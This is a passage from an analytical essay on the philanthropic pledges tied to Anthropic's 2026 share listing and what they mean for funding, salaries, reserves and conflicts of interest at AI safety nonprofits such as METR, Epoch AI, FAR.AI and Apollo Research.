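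Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares that employees and others are due to receive. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $87.64 on November 23. A planned donation valued at the opening price had lost 21 percent of its value within three trading days.

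*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), published on November 28, put the company's market value closer to $1 trillion but doesn't include the calculation. If that figure counts the same shares as the $1.5 trillion figure, the share price would be about $55.

The table shows what the main promises are worth at the listing price. The employee and match figures come from a TechCrunch estimate that Canelakes reported, adjusted from about $95 a share to $83.

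| Source | Value at $83 a share | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | Revocable, with a lock-up of up to a year on most of the shares |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Shares held by a company that Anthropic owns, with no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic's match on employee gifts | $46 billion | Depends on employees' gifts |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20 billion | Mostly in lock-up until spring 2027 |

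#### The founders

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80 percent of their shares to philanthropy. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reported that they together held about 1.69 billion shares. At $83 each, 80 percent of those shares would be worth $112 billion.

In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which would put the pledge at about $21 billion. By October, Sataua valued the pledge at $79 billion. Almost all of the increase came from a higher valuation of the same shares, since the founders had not promised a larger percentage. A lower valuation would shrink the pledge just as quickly.

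Anthropic's prospectus describes its founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. *Dario Amodei's 80% pledge is 'voluntary, revocable', Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026) confirms from the filing that the pledges are not legally binding. The founders have not decided who will receive the money or when.

Founders often delay giving away most of their shares because they would lose votes. This reason does not apply to Anthropic's founders, who control 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote through a separate company. Sataua reported that each of them can remain in that company while keeping only 2 percent of the shares they held at the listing.

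#### The employees

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program. According to Canelakes, the plan documents filed with the prospectus set a match of 3-to-1 for longer-serving employees and 1-to-1 for newer ones. In its 2022 job postings, Anthropic offered to match gifts of up to half an employee's shares. The limit is reportedly a quarter for people hired since the start of 2025.

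TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion at $95 a share, and that Anthropic would add $53 billion, or 2.3 times as much. If every pledged share receives one of the two match rates, about 65 percent of the pledged stock must qualify for the 3-to-1 rate. Much of the money therefore depends on what people who joined early decide.

Anthropic may offer future hires a less generous donation match, since it has already reduced the match once and other shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors included a large non-cash expense related to its charitable giving.

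#### From pledge to grant

A nonprofit can't use these promises to pay salaries until somebody makes a grant. An employee who has only pledged shares may still own them. Employees can't take back shares they have deposited in a donor-advised fund, but the money may stay there for years.

Some shares have already reached charitable accounts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two agreements among the filing's exhibits that let Dario Amodei vote shares held by charities. No one appears to have published totals for the shares employees have deposited or the grants they have made from them.

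The company's own gifts are easier to trace, but they have mostly gone to other causes. Anthropic has pledged $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other programs. It has also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help those nonprofits use AI. Another $40 million went to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes counts that money as policy spending rather than charity.

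The Public Benefit Fund could eventually give far more. It holds 5 percent of Anthropic, and the company's board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. But the fund may give money directly to groups of people, such as workers affected by AI, as well as to nonprofits. Safety nonprofits have no reason yet to include money from the fund in their budgets.

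### How much might go to AI safety

The most widely quoted estimate of new AI philanthropy is $37 billion a year, from a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy, then assumed that they would give away 10 percent of it each year.

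That rate is high. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out only about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would give $18.5 billion. But Ransohoff thought the total could approach $100 billion a year if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. Berger's estimate of about $40 billion comes from essentially the same calculation, so it isn't independent support for the figure.

The $37 billion estimate covers every cause, and no one appears to have published a reliable figure for AI safety's share. The field's listed funders gave about $550 million in 2025. Another $550 million would be only 1.5 percent of the estimate, and a 10 percent share would be $3.7 billion.

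There are reasons to expect more than 1.5 percent. Nolan reported that most of Anthropic's early employees, who have the best donation match, came from the AI safety community. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* forecast $250 million for AI safety, which would be up to a quarter of that. But Pollard found that charities working on global poverty and animal welfare were also preparing for gifts from lab employees, and that at least one Anthropic founder planned to donate to a US government savings program for children.

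A large increase in funding would also push up salaries. If nonprofits doubled their total spending on researchers' pay, and each 1 percent raise brought 1 percent more people into the field, pay and staff would both rise by about 41 percent. If each 1 percent raise brought in only 0.5 percent more people, the same doubling would raise pay by 59 percent and staff by 26 percent.

This may be one reason to give before the largest gifts arrive, as some donors argued in late 2025. If a nonprofit expects $1.1 million this year and $10 million next year, another $100,000 adds 9 percent to this year's budget but only 1 percent to next year's. An early gift could also pay for managers and recruiting, so the nonprofit can use the later money well.

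### Giving from a lab job or working at a nonprofit

A researcher who cares about AI safety can work at a nonprofit, or stay at a lab and donate money to pay other people to work at one. The lab's donation match makes the second option more attractive than it would be at most employers.

A newer Anthropic employee who receives $600,000 of stock a year could give a quarter of it, or $150,000, and Anthropic would match it, for a total of $300,000. They would still have $450,000 of stock and their salary. An earlier employee with the same amount of stock, the 3-to-1 match and the higher ceiling could give $300,000, and Anthropic would add $900,000, for a total of $1.2 million.

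The 30-researcher nonprofit from the earlier examples pays each researcher $350,000. If the newer employee joins at that salary, the nonprofit gains one researcher. If they stay at the lab, the nonprofit keeps the $350,000 and receives another $300,000. At a labor supply elasticity of 1, an extra researcher costs $770,000, so the combined $650,000 is enough to hire about 0.84 of a researcher, which makes joining slightly better. If the earlier employee stays at the lab, the nonprofit has $1.55 million, enough to hire two researchers.

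| Elasticity | Cost per extra researcher | Yearly gift that equals joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.12 million | $770,000 |
| 1 | $770,000 | $420,000 |
| 2 | $595,000 | $245,000 |

The harder it is to attract researchers with money, the more a lab employee helps by joining in person. The newer employee's $300,000 gift is enough only in the last row, while the earlier employee's $1.2 million is enough in all three. Changes in the share price before the fund can sell can also affect whether a gift is enough. The newer employee's gift becomes $900,000 if the price triples, or $100,000 if it falls by two thirds.

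The comparison assumes that the whole gift goes to AI safety. Someone who would give a third to AI safety and the rest to malaria prevention would contribute $100,000 to the field, and would do more for AI safety by joining the nonprofit. The comparison also assumes that the lab employee is about as good as the researchers the nonprofit could hire with the money. For METR, someone with inside knowledge of a frontier lab could be worth several ordinary hires.

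The lab job also has effects of its own, which the table counts as zero. These effects strengthen the case for staying if the employee makes the lab's models safer, and weaken it if the employee mainly helps the lab build more powerful models and believes those models are dangerous.

An employee deciding whether to leave a lab for a nonprofit should count only the shares that have not yet vested. Employees who leave keep their vested shares and can donate them while working at a nonprofit, although they should check beforehand whether Anthropic would still match the gift.

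### What happens when lab shares rise or fall

When Anthropic's share price rises, its employees can donate more to nonprofits, but they also have more to lose by leaving the company. Nonprofits then have more money for salaries, but recruiting those employees becomes more expensive.

Suppose a nonprofit receives $6 million a year from lab employees, and the researchers it wants to hire each have a lab package of $350,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares a year. The table shows what happens if donations rise and fall in proportion to the share price.

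| Share price | Donations | Lab package | Packages the donations could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | $3 million | $650,000 | 4.6 |
| Unchanged | $6 million | $950,000 | 6.3 |
| Doubled | $12 million | $1.55 million | 7.7 |

When the share price doubles, the nonprofit has twice as much money but can match only 23 percent more pay packages. When the price halves, the nonprofit has half as much money but can still match 73 percent as many packages as before, because lab pay has fallen too.

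Nonprofits don't usually match whole packages, so this effect will be smaller in practice. A nonprofit that competes mainly on base salary can pay for nearly twice as many people when donations double. If labs set new share grants in dollars, a change in share price matters most to people who already have unvested shares.

When lab shares fall, a nonprofit can recruit new people more easily, but donations shrink while the salaries it owes existing staff stay the same. The problem is worse for a nonprofit that raised pay during a boom, since it would be paying higher salaries at a time when it could have hired for less.

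TNW argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI companies will shrink just as the case for checking them grows stronger. Whether the case grows stronger depends on why the shares fall. After a serious accident, outside researchers would have more to investigate and less money to do it with. But shares might also fall because AI progress had slowed or a cheaper competitor had taken customers. If progress had slowed, the work might become less urgent.

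### The FTX precedent

Nonprofits have lost a large donor before. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by Sam Bankman-Fried and others at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed large sums to AI safety and related work. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. The people managing the bankruptcy later tried to recover some of the money that nonprofits had already received.

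A nonprofit that had relied on an FTX grant to hire people could lose the rest of the grant and face a demand to repay what it had already spent. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

Anthropic's situation is different. It has published its accounts and earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Sataua. If its shares fell because investors lost confidence, that would not entitle anyone to demand the return of an ordinary gift. And once a donor-advised fund has sold its shares and holds the money in cash, a later fall in the share price does not reduce that money.

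The number of donors is a less reassuring difference. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the nonprofit Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in the donation program, so a nonprofit could have dozens of them as donors. That would protect it if a few lost interest, but not if the share price collapsed, because all of them would become poorer at once.

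Large funders' budgets may also depend partly on technology shares. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025. Their main fortune comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also invests heavily in AI. A general fall in technology shares could reduce lab employees' gifts and the main funder's budget at the same time.

FTX's collapse was in one respect worse for nonprofits than a fall in the labs' share prices would be. The money disappeared while the labs' pay kept rising, so recruiting got no easier. The collapse was also sudden, whereas a falling share price gives a board some warning, which is useful if the board has already decided how to respond.

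### Keeping a reserve

A reserve lets a nonprofit keep paying its staff while it looks for new donors or shrinks gradually. For example, lab employees might fund 40 percent of a nonprofit's $15 million annual payroll, or $6 million. If their giving fell by 60 percent, the nonprofit would lose $3.6 million a year and need a reserve of $7.2 million to cover the gap for two years.

Without the reserve, a nonprofit paying $350,000 per researcher would have to cut about ten jobs. A two-year reserve would give it time to apply to other funders and to leave positions unfilled as people left.

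A fall of 60 percent is large but plausible. Meta's shares lost about three quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, although they later recovered. Donations might fall by less than the share price if employees had already sold shares and deposited the cash, or by more if employees who felt poorer or feared losing their jobs stopped giving altogether.

The nonprofit should keep the reserve in cash or something similarly safe. If it held the $7.2 million in Anthropic shares and they fell by 60 percent, it would have $2.88 million left, which would cover less than ten months of the shortfall. Selling donated shares as soon as possible avoids this. Some donors may object because they expect the price to rise, but they can take that risk with the shares they still own.

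Money saved for a reserve can't be used to raise pay. To save $7.2 million in three years, the nonprofit would have to set aside $2.4 million a year, or 40 percent of what lab employees give it. A 20 percent raise for 30 existing researchers would cost $2.1 million a year. If the board spends the first good year's donations on the raise, the nonprofit will have a larger payroll and no savings to cover it if donations fall.

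The board could also put part of the money toward expenses that are easier to stop, such as computing, fixed-term fellowships or a one-time retention payment. It could limit permanent raises to what its steadier funders would support.

Sharing one reserve across many nonprofits would save little if they all needed it at once. Insurance works well when losses happen to different people at different times. If 30 nonprofits each needed $7.2 million after the same fall in AI shares, a common fund would still have to hold $216 million. However, the funder managing it could prioritize the teams it thought mattered most and withhold money from nonprofits that had found other donors.

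A funder without such a fund can still help by promising to cover, say, half of any fall in lab employees' donations for two years, up to $3.6 million. The nonprofit in the example would then need to save only $3.6 million itself. The promise is most useful if the funder has set aside money for it outside technology shares.

### Will newly rich employees leave the labs?

Lab employees with wealth from shares might also join nonprofits, and some might accept lower pay. An Anthropic employee who has $5 million after selling shares and paying tax could spend about $200,000 a year by withdrawing 4 percent of it. They might take a nonprofit job at $420,000 even if the lab pays $950,000. The difference is about $265,000 a year after tax, or roughly 5 percent of their savings.

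Unvested shares give even rich employees a reason to stay at a lab, since they can still lose several million dollars by leaving this year. The best candidates for a nonprofit may therefore be people whose largest share grants have finished vesting and who have already sold enough shares to feel secure. Many will be early employees, who are also more likely to come from the AI safety community.

Most of these employees can't sell the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so it is too soon to know how many will leave. Some people leave earlier, such as Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned over safety concerns in September, two months before the listing. Nothing in Nolan's account of the resignation suggests that share wealth was the reason.

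If 1 percent of Anthropic's employees joined AI safety nonprofits, the nonprofits would gain 53 people. In the worked example, a nonprofit spends an extra $4.62 million a year on a general raise to gain six people. A nonprofit might do better to contact former colleagues at the labs shortly before the lock-up ends and have suitable jobs ready for them.

But rich employees could instead retire, start a company, or give away their own money full-time. Giving full-time might ease the shortage of grantmakers but not the shortage of researchers. Those who join a nonprofit may want freedom to pursue their own research, and they can easily leave if they don't get it.

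A nonprofit should not lower its advertised salary range just because a wealthy former lab employee would work for less. A lower range would deter equally good candidates who have no shares.

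## Accepting or refusing donations from lab employees

A nonprofit that checks a lab's safety claims may have to pay its researchers close to lab salaries. Some of the people most willing to fund this work are the lab's own employees, who own its shares. If the nonprofit takes their money, it has a financial reason to soften its criticism of the lab, because a critical report may lead these donors to stop giving and may lower the price of the shares that fund their gifts.

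Suppose lab employees cover $6 million of a nonprofit's $15 million payroll, as in the earlier example, and a damaging report lowers the lab's share price by 10 percent. If gifts fall in proportion, the nonprofit loses $600,000 a year, less than the salaries of two researchers. If the report offends the donors and they all stop giving, it loses $6 million a year, enough to pay 17 researchers. The nonprofit would therefore lose far more by upsetting its donors than by lowering the share price. Even if its researchers ignore both risks, readers can't be sure that they do.

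### How METR's policy changed

METR used to be open to some donations from individual lab employees. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR would accept them within limits, such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts below half of its funding. Barnes gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives, along with its free use of the labs' models. The post is probably from 2025, because a reply congratulates METR on an Audacious Project grant "last year", and METR won that grant in 2024.

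In March 2026 METR told Transformer, a publication about AI, that it did not accept money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". METR said it had generally been much stricter in practice, and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Transformer added this information to its article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* in a correction on March 13.

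METR's *Why donate?* now states that METR cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company ...". This excludes even a junior engineer who has never dealt with METR, who could have given under both earlier versions of the rule. The notice has no date, but METR would probably have mentioned it to Transformer in March if it had already applied. Most likely, the March statement described METR's minimum rule, and METR later made its stricter practice official. METR does not appear to have announced the change or given a reason.

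The words "at the direction of" matter because many employees give through donor-advised funds. The fund legally owns the money, so a ban that covered only gifts made by employees might miss the grants they recommend.

A complete ban also avoids a problem with company matches. Under Anthropic's 3-to-1 match, three quarters of the total comes from the company. A nonprofit that accepts donations from lab employees but not from AI companies would have to take the employee's part and refuse the rest. Someone working on METR's fundraising raised a similar question about Google's match for employee gifts. One reply was that the match would give Google no legal hold over METR and was worth taking.

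METR may also have wanted to remain eligible to review Anthropic's work. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The new version provides for outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic wants reviewers without any connection that could create a real or apparent conflict of interest. He explained that they are hard to find because many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and could become "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best suited to the job. He also thought government agencies were unlikely to want to judge particular companies in public.

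A nonprofit that accepts employees' gifts could therefore lose the chance to review the lab. METR has not said whether this affected its decision. Karnofsky also has a conflict of interest, because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. One commenter on the post was astonished that people had discussed the weaker policy at such length without mentioning the family's financial interest.

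### Who funds METR instead

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also names the UK AI Security Institute, pooled funds run by Longview and the German group Effektiv Spenden, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but it does not name Coefficient Giving.

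With these funders, METR can refuse lab employees' money and still advertise research salaries of over $500,000. It is unclear how much the refusal hurts METR. In the post about donations, Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree, but told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed. A new evaluator without such a range of supporters would find it much harder to follow the same rule.

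The rule also allows some financial ties. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive behind Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. Unless they have sold their shares, each has a larger financial stake in Anthropic's success than most employees do. The rule does not mention former employees either, though they keep their vested shares when they leave.

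METR's free use of the labs' models may be worth more than the donations it turns down. If 25 METR researchers each used as much computing as the median OpenAI researcher, their usage would cost $15 million a year at list prices, nearly twice what METR spent in 2024. A lab could end this access with one decision, whereas its employees would each have to decide to stop giving. METR's policy is to disclose any remaining conflicts of interest in its assessments.

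### What other nonprofits accept

Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists paid projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic since 2024, including work for the first two in 2026. When choosing partners, Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial control over anything it can publish, and it promises to disclose industry sponsorship of its research. It makes no policy recommendations, so a lab has less to gain from influencing it than from influencing an evaluator that might call for a model's withdrawal.

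Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, so that it will have more to spend if AI advances quickly and Epoch's work becomes more important. This is a sensible hedge for an employer competing with labs, because lab pay would probably rise then too. But the investments give Epoch a direct stake in the industry it measures, which a cash gift from a lab employee would not.

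FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* caps the nonprofit's revenue from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting on their behalf, at 10 percent of its total revenue. The cap does not mention employees' personal gifts, so it would apparently allow FAR.AI to get half its revenue from the labs' staff.

Transformer found in March that FAR.AI had no published rule on donations from lab employees, and FAR.AI's policy page still contains none. The Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, also had no published rule in March.

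Apollo Research deals with labs more as an auditor would. It asks them to pay a fair market price for evaluations and does not accept work for which payment depends on the result. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also rules out other grants or investments from the organizations Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in one of those organizations take no part in evaluating it.

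Any evaluator that recruits from labs needs a similar rule for its staff, even if it refuses donations. A researcher who arrives from Anthropic with $5 million in vested shares would lose $500,000 if a critical report lowered the share price by 10 percent. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* goes further and bars staff from owning stock in companies they cover or in funds focused on AI. An evaluator could ask new employees to sell their shares, but it would have to keep anyone still in a lock-up off some projects until they could sell.

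The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses contributions from frontier AI companies and does not currently accept personal donations from their employees. It also turns down anonymous gifts above $10,000.

| Organization | Money from AI companies | Donations from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses, but uses their models for free | Refuses |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses | Refuses at present |
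| Apollo Research | Charges for evaluations, refuses other grants and investments from labs it evaluates | Not mentioned in its published norms |
| FAR.AI | Charges for work, up to 10 percent of revenue | Not mentioned in its published policies |
| Epoch AI | Charges for work | Not mentioned in its published policies |

Refusing lab money has not protected Tarbell from accusations of bias. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) describes OpenAI's complaint to NBC News that a Tarbell fellow had written a story about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of AI, appeared in the story and had helped fund Tarbell. A nonprofit that replaced lab employees' gifts with money from the labs' strongest critics would face accusations of bias from the labs' side instead.

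### Do employees favor work that suits their employer?

Donors can shape research without making threats or requests. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum described how this could happen if Anthropic employees gave mostly to evaluations that feed into the company's own policy and to research that improves its models, and little to groups that want Anthropic to slow down or stop. Nonprofits that wanted to grow would then have a reason to choose topics the employees liked.

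Another forum user, quoted by Transformer, predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". The user also warned that nonprofits taking this money could lose public credibility and start to look like lobbyists for Anthropic's shareholders.

The main objection is that employees disagree with one another. The first critic accepted this and noted that people at drug companies donate to groups that criticize the drug industry, but the critic's argument requires only that enough donors have similar views. Suppose employees give $100 million a year and 70 percent of it goes to work their employer would welcome. Groups that criticize the labs could still use the other $30 million to hire far more people than they can now, although their share of the field's money might shrink.

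There is some evidence of disagreement, but most of it concerns people who have left. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Nolan reported that the protesters wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement. Current employees may be less willing to pay for work that could hurt their company.

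Political donations by Anthropic's employees show support for AI regulation, but not that the employees will fund work their employer opposes. By March 2026 they had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom AI safety advocates have backed. But Anthropic itself had given $20 million to a group that supports Bores and other candidates who favor AI safety rules.

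Gifts to Anthropic's opponents would be better evidence, but they may be hard to see. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for an international pause in AI development, is willing to take money from lab employees. It keeps some donors' names private, and its director said that fear of retaliation from an AI company is one legitimate reason for a donor to want privacy.

The forum critic made some predictions that could test the theory within five years. One is that money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40 percent of funding for AI safety nonprofits. If other donors give $1 billion a year, Anthropic shareholders would have to give about $670 million a year to reach 40 percent. Another is that organizations calling for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest of the field.

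But slower growth would be weak evidence against the employees, because other funders may also dislike these groups. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests, even though most of Coefficient Giving's money came from Facebook. A better test would compare what lab employees fund with what other donors in the same field fund.

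Some of the influence critics worry about comes from a shared worldview rather than donations. Many people at the nonprofits that monitor labs think like Anthropic's staff, so an evaluator could refuse every gift and still overlook a problem. Hiring some people from outside this community might help more than changing donors.

Lab employees also know things that other donors don't. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has strongly criticized effective altruism, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. But he was very enthusiastic about Anthropic's employees using their wealth to improve their own industry, because it is the subject they know best. An engineer who has seen a lab cut corners may be better at choosing a useful safety project than a foundation with no technical staff.

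### Partial safeguards

A nonprofit that wants some of this money can set limits on accepting it. The table shows how well each limit addresses the two financial reasons to go easy on a lab.

| Safeguard | Donors' influence | Nonprofit's stake in the share price |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on employees' share of income | Reduced | Reduced |
| No gifts from senior decision-makers | Reduced | Remains |
| Giving through a pooled fund | Reduced, but fund managers gain influence | Remains |
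| Disclosing donors | Remains | Remains |
| Endowment held outside AI shares | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Selling shares before the gift | Remains | Removed only for money already given |

#### Caps

METR's old limit of 50 percent on donations from lab employees gave it little protection. Under that limit, a nonprofit with a $15 million payroll could have taken almost $7.5 million from lab employees, and losing that money would have cost it about 21 researchers at $350,000 each. With a 10 percent cap, it would have lost about four. The cap should also apply to each lab separately, since a nonprofit that gets 45 percent of its income from Anthropic's staff is in a worse position to judge Anthropic than one that gets 9 percent from the staff of each of five labs.

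A cap can also force a nonprofit to refuse donations when it most needs them. If a nonprofit receives $6 million from lab employees and $9 million from others, the employees supply 40 percent of the total. If the others cut their gifts to $5 million, the employees' share rises to 55 percent, and under a 50 percent cap the nonprofit would have to turn away some of the employees' money.

#### Excluding decision-makers

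This rule prevents the most obvious abuse, in which an executive funds an evaluator and also decides what it may see inside the lab. It also excludes the founders, who own most of the shares pledged to charity. But an early engineer with no authority can be rich enough to supply a quarter of a small nonprofit's budget. The nonprofit would also need to decide what to do if a regular donor joined the team that handles its reports.

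#### Pooled funds

If employees give to a fund and its managers choose the grantees, no single donor can punish a nonprofit for a critical report. But the managers still want donors to give again, and may avoid grants that would upset them. The managers' own relationships can also affect their choices. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of the funder's team members are active in, or close to, the organizations and communities that benefit from its grants.

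Pooling donations also concentrates funding decisions. Coefficient Giving has asked for more AI safety funders, partly to correct its blind spots. Hundreds of newly rich employees won't become those funders if they all give their money to Coefficient Giving.

METR refuses gifts made at the direction of lab employees but accepts money from Longview's pooled funds, to which lab employees may contribute. If Longview's managers decide independently to fund METR, the employees have not directed the gift, but METR may still be spending the employees' money. PauseAI UK addresses this by examining recommendations from major donor advisers much as it examines direct donations.

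#### Disclosure

Disclosure lets readers judge a nonprofit's work with its funding in mind, but it doesn't change the donors or their interests. Its usefulness also depends on what the nonprofit discloses. Epoch names donors of $70,000 or more but generally not their employers, so 20 gifts of $60,000 from people at one lab would bring in $1.2 million without appearing on the list.

The timing of disclosure also matters. OpenAI paid for Epoch's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems did not know this until OpenAI announced its results on the benchmark in December 2024. Epoch later admitted it should have been more open with them.

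Publishing donors' names can also deter employees who want to fund their employer's critics, and their gifts raise the least concern. A nonprofit could instead tell its board who the donors are and publish only the total given by each lab's employees. PauseAI UK partly does this by asking anyone giving more than £10,000 about major financial interests in AI and having its board decide whether to accept the donation.

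#### Endowments and selling shares

An endowment gives a nonprofit the most independence, because donors can't take back what they have already given. But to spend $6 million a year while withdrawing 4 percent, a nonprofit would need $150 million. One that expected to do its most important work in the next ten years could instead spend down $60 million in cash. Donors would regain some influence if the nonprofit hoped for a second gift, so it would help to agree at the start that there won't be one.

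Selling donated shares at once is much easier, and it protects the gift from a later fall in the share price. It does less to protect the nonprofit's independence, because next year's gift still depends on that price and the donor probably still owns other shares in the lab.

### When refusal is worth the cost

At the earlier estimate of $770,000 per extra researcher, a nonprofit that turns down $6 million a year gives up about eight researchers. That could be a good trade for an evaluator whose main work is judging a particular lab, because eight more researchers would not help much if the public and regulators didn't believe its reports.

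A group that develops techniques for making models safer has less reason to refuse donations from lab employees, because other researchers can test whether a technique works, whoever paid for it. Donors could still steer the group toward problems their lab finds useful, but some of those problems may be worth solving anyway. A training program such as MATS has even less reason to refuse, provided donors have no say in which fellows or mentors it chooses.

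A nonprofit can refuse donations from lab employees without leaving work unfunded if donors coordinate on who funds what. Suppose an evaluator and a technical research group each need $10 million, and lab employees and Coefficient Giving each have $10 million to give. If both donors split their money equally between the two nonprofits, half of the evaluator's income comes from lab employees. If Coefficient Giving instead funds the evaluator and the employees fund the research group, both nonprofits are still fully funded and the evaluator takes no money from lab employees.

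This arrangement works only if the employees are happy to fund the research group. Some may care only about evaluation, and then refusing their money means less safety work. The arrangement also makes the evaluator dependent on Coefficient Giving, so it would be safer if the evaluator had some money from governments and from foundations outside AI, as METR does.

A funder that wants to keep evaluators independent should make its offer before they start accepting donations from lab employees. An evaluator that already pays 17 people with $6 million a year from those donors can't adopt METR's rule until another funder agrees to cover their salaries.
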